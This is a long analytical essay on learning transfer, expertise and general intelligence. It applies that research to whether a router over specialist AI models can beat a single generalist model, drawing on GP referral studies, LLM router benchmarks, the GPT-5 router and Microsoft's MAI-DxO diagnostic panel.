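People are better at applying a solution to a new problem when they have seen more than one example. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, tried to help students draw a general principle from a single story by having them summarize it, telling them the principle or showing them a diagram. None of these methods helped much. Students who compared two stories with the same solution often worked out the principle for themselves, and those who described it best were the most likely to solve the tumor problem.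 The stated principle and the diagram also helped once students had two stories. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) also found that better descriptions went with more transfer, with or without a hint, but noted that most studies test people immediately and in the same setting.

Krakauer and colleagues believe that a short explanation can replace a lot of training. But in these experiments, an explanation helped students little until they had two examples to connect it to. This is consistent with the study of epilepsy patients, who had practised for a whole session before anyone explained the rule.

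### When people know which method to use

Novick and Holyoak (1991), in *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, found a different obstacle. They taught 75 students to solve a problem about the number of plants in a garden, then gave them one about a marching band with between 45 and 200 members. Rows of 12, 8 or 3 leave one band member over, while rows of 5 leave nobody over.

The method from the garden problem starts with the least common multiple of 12, 8 and 3, which is 24. The size of the band must be one more than a multiple of 24:

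$$25,\;49,\;73,\;97,\;121,\;145,\;\ldots$$

The only number in this list that is divisible by 5 and between 45 and 200 is 145.

Only 19% of students used the method successfully without a hint, compared with 35% of those told that the garden problem was relevant and 37% of those also told how its concepts corresponded to the new ones. Among students told exactly which numbers corresponded, 50% succeeded. The rest still failed, even though they knew which problem to copy and which numbers to substitute. They probably hadn't forgotten the method, since 9 of 11 students who never transferred it in a pilot study could still recall it. Typical mistakes were stopping after finding 24 or listing multiples of 25.

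Kilov cites these low success rates as evidence that people are bad at reasoning by analogy. But about 60% of the students solved the band problem, and the rate didn't differ reliably between hints. Many of those who didn't use the taught method tried multiples of 12 or 5 instead, which worked but took longer, an average of 8.8 minutes against 6.2. Although these students didn't transfer the method they had seen once, they solved the problem with arithmetic they had learned years earlier for other purposes, which is also a kind of transfer.

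In a second experiment, with 132 students, transfer of the method had a correlation of 0.33 with scores on the mathematics section of a college entrance exam. Its correlation with scores on a general test of verbal analogies was only 0.15, which could be chance. This supports Kilov's view that using an analogy takes knowledge of the subject. However, the students' average on the analogy test was around the 90th percentile for the final year of high school, and a correlation is hard to detect when nearly everyone does well.

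### Experts outside their usual conditions

Kilov also cites many studies of people with years of practice. Surgeons' experience in the operating theater didn't predict their scores on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery, though earlier practice on the simulator did. Neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases. Radiologists spend their working lives searching images, but they were no better than other people at *Where's Waldo?*, in which the reader looks for one small figure in a crowded picture.

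How much these results show depends on whom the researchers compared. The surgical study compared surgeons with one another, so it doesn't show whether they would do better than people who had never operated. Similarly, a neurologist may be much worse than a cardiologist at diagnosing heart disease but much better than a lawyer. To find out how much medical knowledge carries over, researchers need to compare the neurologist with the lawyer. The simulator in the surgical study may also be a poor imitation of surgery. That would help explain a separate finding, cited by Kilov, that simulator scores were poor predictors of performance on patients.

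The picture search is a fairer test because it compared radiologists with non-experts. Its results suggest that radiologists learn what disease looks like in a scan and don't become better at searching in general. But the non-experts had also spent their lives looking for things, such as their keys or a face in a crowd, so radiology training may have had little room to improve general search skill.

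Chess provides some of the best evidence that experts rely on stored patterns. Strong players can glance at a position from a real game and remember far more of it than beginners can. Kilov notes that most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are arranged randomly, though Gobet and Simon showed in 1996 that stronger players still remember slightly more of a random board.

Experts recognize general principles within their own fields. According to *Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories*, they tend to group problems by underlying structure, while novices tend to go by appearances. For example, a physics novice may group all the ramp problems together, while a physicist may group one of them with a spring problem because energy is conserved in both. The physicist uses a compact idea much as Krakauer and colleagues describe, but only within physics.

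In one study, bridge players played against a computer under altered rules. Kilov reports that the more expert players found it harder to adapt. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, add that the experts still played the altered game better than the novices. Changes to the game's deep structure gave experts more trouble than novices, while changes in its appearance bothered the novices more. If an expert's score fell from 90 to 70 and a novice's from 40 to 35, the expert would have lost more but would still be much the better player, so much of the old skill must have carried over.

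Bilalić and colleagues doubt that such studies test experts at all, because someone who knows bridge isn't yet an expert in a game with different rules. Some of the results may also be unreliable. In one study they describe, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the surface of the liquid in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled replication found the opposite.

### Chess players and familiar solutions

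A familiar solution can prevent someone from seeing a better one. Kilov writes that this happened to expert chess players, but that less experienced players found the better move. He cites Bilalić and colleagues, but their results suggest the opposite.

In one chess experiment, players had to find the shortest win in a position where White could force checkmate in five moves with a famous sequence called smothered mate, or in three moves with a less familiar one. Players who missed the three-move win then saw almost the same position, with one black piece moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. A group of weaker players saw only this second version.

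| Level | Players | Found the shorter mate when smothered mate was possible | Found it when smothered mate was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Master | 6 | 100% | Not tested |
| International Master | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | 8 | Not tested | 0% |

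The researchers also tried the first version on some other players below Candidate Master, and none found the shorter mate. In an earlier study by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, which Kilov also cites, 10 of the 12 players missed the better solution after practising the familiar one. According to Bilalić and colleagues, Saariluoma said the two exceptions were a master and the only Grand Master.

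Kilov is right that knowledge can get in an expert's way. Candidate Masters, who are far stronger than average players, did no better with smothered mate on the board than average players did without it. Experts also underestimate the problem. Twelve experts who knew both solutions guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, but no Candidate Master did. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, tracked expert players' eye movements and found that their first idea kept drawing their attention to whatever fitted it, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives.

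Greater expertise seems to have overcome this rigidity. Extra effort wasn't the reason, since everyone noticed smothered mate first and then typically searched for only another seven to ten seconds. Bilalić and colleagues think the Grand Masters found the shorter mate because they remembered its pattern better. If so, the study contradicts Kilov's account of who adapts but supports his broader idea that experts look flexible because they have stored so many patterns.

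### Luck and lasting differences between scientists

Kilov thinks that runs of scientific breakthroughs may be largely luck. He bases this on the theory of blind variation and selective retention, which predicts that every attempt has about the same chance of success, so the most prolific scientists should have the most breakthroughs.

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues counted the citations that papers by 2,887 physicists each received in their first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn won one for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

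Random timing fits the theory, but it doesn't mean that all scientists have the same chance of success. Sinatra and colleagues tested a model in which scientists differed only in how many papers they wrote. They rejected it because it didn't match the observed careers. Their better model gives each scientist a personal factor, $Q$:

$$\text{citations}=Q\times p$$

Here $p$ is the potential of a project, which the model draws at random from the same distribution for everyone. The study describes three physicists who each wrote about 100 papers but had $Q$ values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. If each had a project with a potential of 20, they could expect about 200, 66 and 30 citations. Most physicists' $Q$ stayed about the same throughout their careers, and $Q$ identified Nobel laureates better than total citations or number of papers did.

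We can use the study's estimates to compare the roles of luck and $Q$. On a logarithmic scale, $Q$ has a variance of 0.21 and $p$ has a variance of 0.93, with no correlation between them. The share of the variation between single papers that comes from $Q$ is therefore

$$\frac{0.21}{0.21+0.93}\approx 18\%$$

Luck accounts for the rest, if we count everything about a project that the scientist doesn't consistently influence as luck. But it tends to average out over a career. For scientists with 50 papers each, the share of the variation in average log citations that comes from $Q$ is

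$$\frac{0.21}{0.21+0.93/50}\approx 92\%$$

In Kilov's coin-flip comparison, the data suggest that some scientists' coins land heads more often. A single breakthrough may be mostly luck, but luck and hard work alone don't explain why some people keep producing influential papers.

Nobody knows what $Q$ consists of. It could reflect a talent for reusing deep ideas, a large stock of narrow knowledge, good training, a famous university or a popular field. And citations measure influence, which isn't the same as creativity. The finding therefore weakens the claim that repeated success is mostly chance, but it doesn't show that Krakauer and colleagues are right about the cause.

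### What test scores have in common

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even tests as different as defining words and rotating shapes. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and explained it with a general factor common to all the tests. John Carroll's *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) reanalyzed more than 460 sets of test scores and repeatedly found such a factor. Schmidt and Hunter estimated in 1998 that general mental ability also correlates at 0.56 with success in job training and at 0.51 with job performance. Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that such estimates were too high, and lowered the one for job performance to 0.31.

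The general factor summarizes differences between people, and several quite different kinds of mind could produce it. It therefore doesn't settle whether a person's skills are isolated from one another, as in the archipelago, though if they were, we might expect someone's vocabulary not to predict how well they rotate shapes.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that it doesn't require any general ability. In his sampling theory, the mind has a large number of small, independent processes and each test draws on many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 processes and each test uses a random 500. Any two tests will share about 250. If the processes vary equally between people and each score is the sum of the processes involved, the expected correlation between two tests is

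$$\frac{250}{500}=0.5$$

Every pair of tests would then have a positive correlation, although no single process affects them all.

The mutualism theory, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the general factor of intelligence through development. Abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, so they read more and learn facts that help in other subjects. By adulthood, people who score well on one kind of test tend to score well on others, even though no common cause lies behind the scores.

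Process overlap theory, from Kovacs and Conway (2016), falls somewhere in between. In this theory, each test needs some specialized processes, along with some from a smaller set that many tests use, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions. These shared processes act as a bottleneck. If someone loses track of the question halfway through, good spatial skills won't make up for it. Because many tests share the bottleneck, people who score well on one tend to score well on the others.

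None of these theories requires a single mechanism of intelligence, but all of them connect skills to one another. Skills share parts in the first and third theories and support one another's growth in the second. Even unconnected skills could have a general factor if good schools or nutrition improved them all, much as a company's wealth could improve all its specialist models.

Training one skill, however, does little for unrelated ones. Sala and Gobet reviewed studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) and found that the wider benefits were small, and smaller still in the best-designed studies. This agrees with Kilov and is some evidence against mutualism, although a few months of lessons may be too short to show effects that build up over a childhood. It's possible that some people learn most things faster than others, but that learning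 chess doesn't make anyone a faster learner.

### The multiple-demand network

Brain research provides more direct evidence of shared machinery. The neuroscientist John Duncan uses the name "multiple-demand network" for regions of the frontal and parietal lobes that become active during many kinds of difficult task. In 2013, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher scanned people doing seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations, and found that the same regions were generally more active when the tasks got harder. Woolgar and colleagues reported in 2010 that patients with more damage to this network had lost more of their ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while damage elsewhere had no such relationship.

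The archipelago has no obvious counterpart to this network, but we can't tell from brain activity what the regions contribute. They might hold abstract ideas that people reuse across fields, or they might only keep attention on the current step, in which case the knowledge itself could still be in separate islands.

In 2005, Chein and Schneider compared brain scans from before and after practice and found that activity in the brain's general control regions usually fell as people became skilled. People may use these shared regions to learn a task and then depend more on specialized patterns. This would also explain why experts' skills can be narrow even though people are good at learning new things.

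### Acquiring skills compared with having them

Some experts may be better prepared than others to learn something new. In *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986), Hatano and Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who understand why the procedures work and can change them. A routine cook needs the recipe, while an adaptive cook can replace a missing ingredient. The distinction is plausible, but when researchers call someone adaptive after watching them adapt, they haven't explained how the person did it.

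In a 1998 study, Sam Wineburg asked two historians to read documents about Abraham Lincoln's views on race. One was an expert on the period, while the other knew little about it and was confused at first. But the second historian kept noticing what he didn't understand, looked for answers in the documents and eventually reached an interpretation much like the specialist's. His way of reading historical sources carried over to a subject he didn't know well. The study involved only two people, both historians, so it can't show how far such habits carry over.

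Most of the experiments that Kilov cites would miss this kind of transfer, because they test people on a new task without giving them time or material to learn it. Bransford and Schwartz made this criticism of transfer research in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999). They describe fifth-graders and college students who had to plan how to save the bald eagle. Both groups wrote poor plans, but when the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the children asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about ecosystems. Their questions suggested that the college students were much better prepared to learn the answer, which the plans alone had not shown.

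The evidence on existing skills therefore favors Kilov. Experts depend heavily on patterns from their own fields, and people often overlook useful analogies or fail to adapt a method they remember. The evidence on acquiring skills is thinner but less favorable to him, because people show an ability to learn that a fixed archipelago lacks. They solve problems in other ways when transfer fails, learn more from two examples than from one, and seem to use some of the same brain regions for many new tasks.

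A better test would measure learning directly. Researchers could invent a complicated machine, so nobody had stored patterns for it, and teach people to diagnose its faults. They might recruit doctors, car mechanics and people whose jobs involve no diagnosis, match them on general test scores, and count how many examples each group needs to reach 90% accuracy. Half of each group would get a hint that the task resembles a kind of diagnosis they already know.

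If the doctors and mechanics needed as many examples as everyone else even with the hint, their expertise would be as narrow as Kilov believes. If they learned faster only with the hint, they would have useful knowledge but fail to retrieve it without it. The researchers could then change how the machine works and test whether people who understood the old machine need fewer examples to adapt than people who had only memorized its faults.

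## How much general ability the referring doctor or router needs

Most students who had read the fortress story could solve the tumor problem once someone told them that a story might help. A system of specialists needs something to supply that kind of hint for every problem. In medicine this is the job of the GP, who is a generalist. If a collection of AI specialists also needs a generalist, splitting up the work has only moved the general ability into the referrer.

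### The regress

Choosing the right expert seems to require understanding the problem. A referrer that understood every problem would already be a general intelligence. One that didn't would need help choosing, and any other referrer it asked would face the same difficulty.

The usual reply to this regress is that recognizing a kind of problem takes much less knowledge than solving it. A homeowner with water coming through the ceiling can call a plumber without knowing how to repair a pipe. On this view, the regress ends with a referrer who knows a little about everything. But if the water is coming from the roof, a plumber is the wrong choice, and the homeowner may not know enough to suspect the roof.

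The reply works well once a blood test shows that the woman with fatigue, weight loss and low mood has low sodium. Her GP has to know that failing adrenal glands can lower sodium and that endocrinologists treat them, but not how to confirm Addison's disease or adjust hormone doses. Before the test, the problem is much harder to recognize. Depression is far more common than Addison's disease and could account for all three symptoms, so the GP has to doubt a diagnosis that seems to fit. A clinic could make this easier by measuring sodium in every patient with unexplained weight loss, so that even a GP who had never thought of Addison's disease would see the abnormal result.

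How often a problem is easy to recognize depends on the mix of problems that arrive. *A differentiated approach to referrals from general practice* (Vedsted and Olesen, 2015) cites a study in which Danish GPs classified the symptoms that cancer patients had first brought to them. Half were alarm symptoms that suggested cancer, 20% were serious but not specific to cancer, and 30% were vague. Of the patients whose symptoms the GP considered vague, half waited at least a month longer for a diagnosis than patients with alarm symptoms, and a quarter waited at least two and a half months longer.

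### When specialists beat a generalist

A referrer doesn't have to be perfect, and we can work out how good it must be. Let $s$ be a specialist's chance of solving a problem from its own field, $m$ the chance of success after a referral to the wrong specialist, and $g$ a generalist's chance of solving the problem alone. If the referrer chooses correctly with probability $q$, the specialists do better when

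$$qs+(1-q)m>g,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{g-m}{s-m}$$

Suppose $s=0.95$, $m=0.40$ and $g=0.85$. These values are invented, but they show how the formula behaves:

$$\frac{0.85-0.40}{0.95-0.40}\approx 0.82$$

For referral to help, the referrer must be correct about 82% of the time. If the generalist improves to 0.92, the requirement rises to about 95%, and if the generalist becomes better than the specialists, even perfect referral won't help. Progress in general models therefore raises the accuracy the referrer needs.

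Many tasks involve several fields. Suppose a task has three parts from different fields and fails if any part fails. The referrer is right 95% of the time for each part, and this time we count every wrong referral as a failure. The specialists and the generalist then succeed with probabilities of

$$(0.95\times0.95)^3\approx0.735,\qquad 0.85^3\approx0.614$$

The specialists keep a clear lead, but only if they pass their work to one another without mistakes. Three specialists working in sequence need two handoffs. If each handoff fails 15% of the time, their chance of success falls to

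$$0.735\times0.85^2\approx0.53$$

With these numbers, the generalist wins once each handoff fails more than about 8.6% of the time.

The calculation treats the three parts as independent, which probably underestimates the generalist's chance of success. A generalist who understands a case well is likely to get all of its parts right, and one who misunderstands it may get them all wrong. If success on the parts were correlated like this, the chance of completing the whole task would be higher than 61%, but no higher than 85%.

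Some problems fit no specialist. Suppose the specialists solve 40% of these, the same share as after a wrong referral, while the generalist solves 60%. On ordinary problems from a single field, specialists with a 95% accurate referrer succeed about 92% of the time, 7 percentage points more than the generalist. The generalist would do better overall if more than about 27% of problems fitted no specialist. Up to a quarter of patients with unexpected weight loss never get a diagnosis that explains it, so a share of that size is possible in some areas of medicine.

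Denmark has created diagnostic centers, medical units with access to many specialties, for patients who are clearly ill but fit no existing pathway. The GP first orders a standard set of blood tests, urine tests and scans, and can refer the patient to a center if the results don't explain the symptoms. Vedsted and Olesen list weight loss and fatigue among the most common symptoms at referral, so the woman would be a typical patient. About 15–20% of the people referred turn out to have cancer.

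These centers offer a practical way out of the regress. A GP who can't tell which specialist a patient needs only has to recognize that something is seriously wrong, and the "GP's gut feeling" is one of the usual grounds for referral. But someone at the center must then consider the whole patient, so the system still relies on a generalist, though one with better equipment and more colleagues to ask.

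### When patients must see a GP first

Some health systems let patients see a specialist only if a GP agrees, which is called gatekeeping. In others, patients can refer themselves. Comparing the two should give some idea of how much a trained generalist adds.

*Impact of GP gatekeeping on quality of care* (Sripa, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 25 studies, 17 of them from the United States. In the only randomized trial, gatekeeping reduced visits to specialists by 0.57 per patient per year and hospital stays by 0.14. Most of the studies of cost found lower spending with gatekeeping, but one American study found spending 29% higher. Women in plans with gatekeeping had more cancer screening, but patients were generally less satisfied. Few studies measured whether patients' health improved. An earlier review of 26 studies by Velasco Garrido and colleagues, also summarized in *Gatekeeping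 or Provider Choice for Sustainable Health Systems?*, found the effect on health unclear too.

Two of the studies in the review by Sripa and colleagues found that gatekeepers made the correct diagnosis in only 31% and 43.6% of cases. But both studies concerned surgical departments, and a GP who mistakes one kind of lump for another may still choose the right surgeon. We should expect some wrong diagnoses to be followed by correct referrals if recognizing a kind of problem is easier than solving it. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to count wrong referrals separately from wrong diagnoses.

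The most worrying evidence comes from Vedsted and Olesen, who compared European countries and found the lowest one-year cancer survival in those with strong gatekeeping. They suggest that GPs in these countries may have become too reluctant to refer, and that slow or rationed access to tests may have delayed diagnosis. If slow tests are the main cause, patients would face delays even if their GPs were excellent at recognizing cancer.

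Treasure (2011) points out in *Are the serious problems in cancer survival partly rooted in gatekeeper principles?* that differences in how doctors date a diagnosis could also produce part of the gap. Suppose two patients each die 53 weeks after first seeing a doctor. One went straight to a specialist and had a biopsy at once, so this patient counts as a one-year survivor. The other saw a GP first and had a biopsy four weeks later. This patient died 49 weeks after the diagnosis and does not count as a one-year survivor.

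Later evidence also makes a simple link unlikely. Across 14 countries, there was no significant overall correlation between cancer survival and how likely patients were to see a primary-care doctor first, although lung cancer survival was lower in countries where they usually did. *General practitioners' clinical decision-making in patients that could have cancer* presented 427 GPs with descriptions of patients who had a low but real risk of cancer. GPs in the Baltic states were more likely to order a key test or refer the patient than GPs in four Nordic countries, even though cancer survival is lower in the Baltic states. Doctors may act differently in a busy clinic than they say they would in a survey, but the result doesn't suggest that GPs' reluctance to test or refer explains the difference in survival.

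Studies of the supply of doctors are more favorable to generalists. Basu (2019) found lower mortality in parts of the United States with more primary-care doctors. In *more primary care physicians lead to longer life spans* (2019), Duff-Brown reports that 10 more primary-care doctors per 100,000 people were associated with 51.5 more days of life expectancy, compared with 19.2 days for 10 more specialists. The estimate for primary care has a 95% confidence interval of 29.5 to 73.5 days, according to I.M. Matters' *Greater supply of primary care physicians linked to longer life expectancy* (2019). The average county had 41.4 primary-care doctors per 100,000 people in 2015, so adding 10 would be an increase of about a quarter.

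This doesn't show that the extra doctors caused the longer lives. Doctors may prefer to work in places where people are already healthier, and *Primary care supply and quality of care in England* notes that few studies of this kind deal with such problems. Even if extra doctors do lengthen lives, good referrals may account for only a small part of the benefit, because primary-care doctors also treat illnesses, give vaccines and manage blood pressure.

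### Software that checks referrals

In the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, a GP's referral goes to a second gatekeeper, who authorizes it or asks for more information. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* (Vergara, Oliveira et al., 2025) describes an AI model for this decision, developed on 45,039 past referrals in five specialties and tested on 1,750 referrals handled by a different center. Two experienced physicians reviewed each of these 1,750 and agreed on the right decision.

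The model was right in 71.6% of cases and the human gatekeepers in 52.2%. However, the right decision was to ask for more information in 67.3% of cases, so always asking for more information would have been almost as accurate as the model. The gatekeepers authorized about 74% of the referrals, when only 33% should have been authorized. As a result, they authorized 89.7% of the referrals that warranted immediate authorization, while the model authorized only 54.2% of them.

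The model had also been trained on decisions by gatekeepers at another center, who had authorized only 37% of referrals, so part of its advantage may come from different habits at the two centers. The two reviewing physicians initially disagreed about a fifth of the cases, although they followed the same written rules. Sorting referrals is evidently not trivial, even after a GP has examined the patient and chosen the specialty, and the model did not have to do either of those tasks.

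There is little other evidence on AI and referral. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, found no study in which AI reduced unnecessary referrals as measured against an independent standard. *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage* (Foley, Hession and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for the first systematic review of how well AI sorts referral letters.

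### How software routers perform

Routers between language models are easier to study, because researchers can send the same question to every model and see which ones answer it correctly. Developers train many routers on such results from thousands of questions, so that the router can predict from the text of a new question which model will do best. Other routers learn from people's preferences between answers or estimate how difficult a question is. A cascade tries a cheap model first and moves on to a more expensive one if the answer gets a low score.

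Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 sets of questions. One part of the comparison used 20 small models of about the same size, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| RouterDC, the weakest router tested | 61.3% |
| The best single model for everything | 68.0% |
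| Avengers, the strongest router tested | 71.9% |
| The best model for each set of questions, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A correct model for each question whenever one exists, chosen in hindsight | 91.6% |

We can put these scores into the break-even formula. Let the best model for each set of questions stand for the right specialist, a random model for the wrong one, and the best single model for the generalist. A router then has to be right at least this often:

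$$q>\frac{68.0-48.8}{73.1-48.8}\approx79\%$$

By the same method, Avengers chose correctly about 95% of the time and RouterDC about half the time. The true figures are probably lower, because a router that misses the best model will often pick one better than average. But the threshold is close to the 82% in the invented example, and only some routers meet it.

Avengers is also quite simple: it groups similar questions and relies on how well each model did on each group, so it needs no neural-network training of its own. Some other routers first turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Li and colleagues replaced the program that does this with much weaker ones, and the results hardly changed. They think much of what routers achieve comes from recognizing broad subjects, such as mathematics or code. This supports the view that a referrer needs only shallow knowledge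 to recognize a kind of problem.

However, recognizing the subject was of limited value, because even a perfect choice of model for each set of questions would have gained only 5 points over the best single model. To gain much more, a router would have to identify which model can answer a particular question, and the routers did this badly. Finding the right expert matters most when few models have the right answer. When three or fewer of the 20 did, Avengers and EmbedLLM, another leading router, each picked a correct one less than a quarter of the time.

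The perfect score of 91.6% probably overstates what better routing could achieve, because it includes lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four possible answers, at least one would be right with a probability of

$$1-0.75^{20}\approx99.7\%$$

No router could learn in advance which model will guess correctly. The pool also contained only small language models with overlapping abilities. Recognizing the subject would help a router far more if it could call on AlphaFold for a question about protein structure.

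The other part of the comparison used 13 leading models, and GPT-5 had the highest average score. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several did worse than GPT-5 alone. OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7% less accurate, but its score partly reflects the models it chose from, which were its own set.

### The router in GPT-5

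When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began using a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned at length. The choice depended on factors such as how difficult the question seemed and whether the user had asked for careful thought. The router broke on the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Within a week, OpenAI let paying users choose between the two models themselves. In December, it stopped switching models automatically for people on its free plan, who then got the fast model unless they asked for the slower one.

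Both models came from the same company and covered the same subjects, so the router was more like a receptionist who decides how long an appointment a patient needs than a GP who chooses between a psychiatrist and an endocrinologist. Its failure is weak evidence about whether software can recognize fields of knowledge, but it showed millions of people that a system with a faulty router can perform worse than its best model.

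### Judges and the return of the regress

Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, propose dividing the referrer's job between two kinds of program. "Judges" measure how well different models do on qualities such as factual accuracy, legality and lack of bias. Routers use those measurements and the user's priorities to choose among thousands of models. Quirke and colleagues call this "expert orchestration", and most of them work at Martian, a company that sells model routing.

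Quirke and colleagues compare improving one model in every field to making a GP perform brain surgery. The comparison is fair about the surgery, but it assumes a GP who knows when a patient with a headache needs a neurosurgeon. They give that task to the router, which learns it from the judges, and they cite experiments in which a router's quality depended heavily on the quality of its judge. The need for broad knowledge therefore recurs with the judge, which has to know which of two legal opinions is better. This may take as much legal knowledge as writing one. Separate judges for law, medicine and engineering would avoid the need for a universal judge, but something would still have to choose among them.

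In some fields, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A computer can run a program to see whether it works, or verify each step of a formal proof, without being able to write either. A judge in these fields needs little general ability. The woman's case is harder, because her psychiatrist and endocrinologist could both write convincing letters. The judge would have to notice that depression alone doesn't explain her low sodium, or order a hormone test and wait for the result. Judges therefore work best where a test or a strict set of rules can quickly show whether an answer is right.

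Quirke and colleagues argue that specialized systems consistently outperform generalists in demanding fields, and that orchestration could reach AGI sooner than a single model, unless AGI emerges suddenly from a single model. Comparisons of medical models weaken this argument because the strongest general models beat most of the specialists. If specialists don't reliably outperform generalists, even an excellent router can improve results only a little. Their case is stronger on cost, and for fields where general models lack the necessary data.

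### What a GP does besides referring

A GP can treat the cases that a generalist handles well and refer only those in which a specialist would probably do better. The break-even formula leaves this out because it assumes that every problem goes to a specialist. A language model acting as an orchestrator can also keep the problems it handles well, but a simple router can't, because it has no medical knowledge. That is one reason to use a capable generalist as the orchestrator.

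GPs also gather information before they decide. *Doctorina MedBench* (Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, 2026) points out that most medical benchmarks give a model the relevant facts, while a doctor has to work out what is missing and ask for it. If the woman typed only that she felt tired and low, a router would probably choose a model for mental health. A GP would ask about her appetite and weight, and might then order the blood test that changes the diagnosis. Some composed systems, such as Microsoft's diagnostic panel MAI-DxO, also ask questions and order tests, but a router that reads one message and forwards it does not.

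Follow-up matters even more, because it makes mistakes less costly. In the earlier example, a wrong referral leads to failure 60% of the time. Suppose the GP sees the patient again, notices half of these failures, and sends those patients to the right specialist. The chance of success after a wrong referral rises from 0.40 to

$$0.40+0.60\times0.5\times0.95=0.685$$

The referrer now needs to be right the first time in only about 62% of cases, instead of 82%:

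$$\frac{0.85-0.685}{0.95-0.685}\approx0.62$$

A less knowledgeable doctor who checks how each referral turned out could do better than a more knowledgeable one who never hears about the patient again. An AI system could likewise review each specialist's answer and try another specialist if the first one failed. But it would have to recognize the failure, which is difficult when a wrong answer sounds convincing. A GP can notice a failure more easily, because a patient with untreated Addison's disease will usually come back feeling worse.

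Someone also has to be responsible for noticing when a referral was wrong. In Denmark, a GP remains responsible for a patient's diagnosis, even while the patient waits for scans, until the GP sends the patient to a diagnostic center. The center then takes over responsibility and appoints a doctor to take charge. A user whose question goes to the wrong model may not know it was routed at all, so unless the company assigns a person or program to check, the user has to discover the mistake alone.

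## Measured comparisons of composed systems and single models

Even a system with a good router can do worse than one strong model, so researchers have to test the whole system against that model working alone. The results are easy to misread because "many agents" can mean models that learned different fields, copies of one model with different instructions, or repeated attempts by one model at the same problem. Tests with copies or repeated attempts can show whether dividing up the work helps, but testing whether specialists do better than a generalist requires models with different training.

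Extra computing power can also look like teamwork. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems in one attempt, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts is right is

$$1-0.7^5\approx83\%$$

A judge that recognized the right answer only half the time would raise the score from 30% to about 42%, even though the system has no specialists and its parts never cooperate. A fair comparison would match a panel of five agents against five attempts by the single model.

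### A diagnostic panel played by one model

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a benchmark that makes doctors and AI systems gather their own evidence. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers. If a requested test isn't in the file, the model invents a plausible result, so that a missing result doesn't reveal that the test was irrelevant. A second model grades the diagnosis, and test costs come from an American health system's price list.

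Microsoft's diagnostic panel, MAI-DxO, is one language model playing five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another chooses tests. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. All five have the same medical knowledge, so the panel is a test of dividing work into roles and provides little evidence about specialists.

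| System, using OpenAI's o3 model | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel without a budget solved about ten more cases than o3 alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Combining several panels produced a significant gain of about 21 cases, but that setup uses repeated attempts as well as divided roles. A fairer comparison would give o3 alone the same number of attempts and a way to choose among them.

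The savings are more impressive. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and spent $3,431 in total but got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

But o3 alone received only a short prompt explaining how to ask questions and order tests, while the panel's instructions included a strategy for diagnosis. A doctor working alone can also keep a list of hypotheses and look for evidence against the leading one. If o3 did as well as the panel when given the same advice in one prompt, the benefit would come from the advice and not from the division into roles.

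MAI-DxO's widely quoted advantage over human doctors is even harder to interpret. The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years of experience and were right in 19.9% of cases, and the best scored 41%. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the scores in the table cover all 304. Seventeen were primary-care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They couldn't use search engines, language models or other online sources, or refer a patient to a specialist.

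The comparison therefore excluded the human version of a composed system. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether an AI should compete with one physician or with a whole hospital team. They attribute the best models' success to combining a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. This explanation is a better fit for the forecast that one model will absorb the specialists than for the argument in favor of a panel.

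### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

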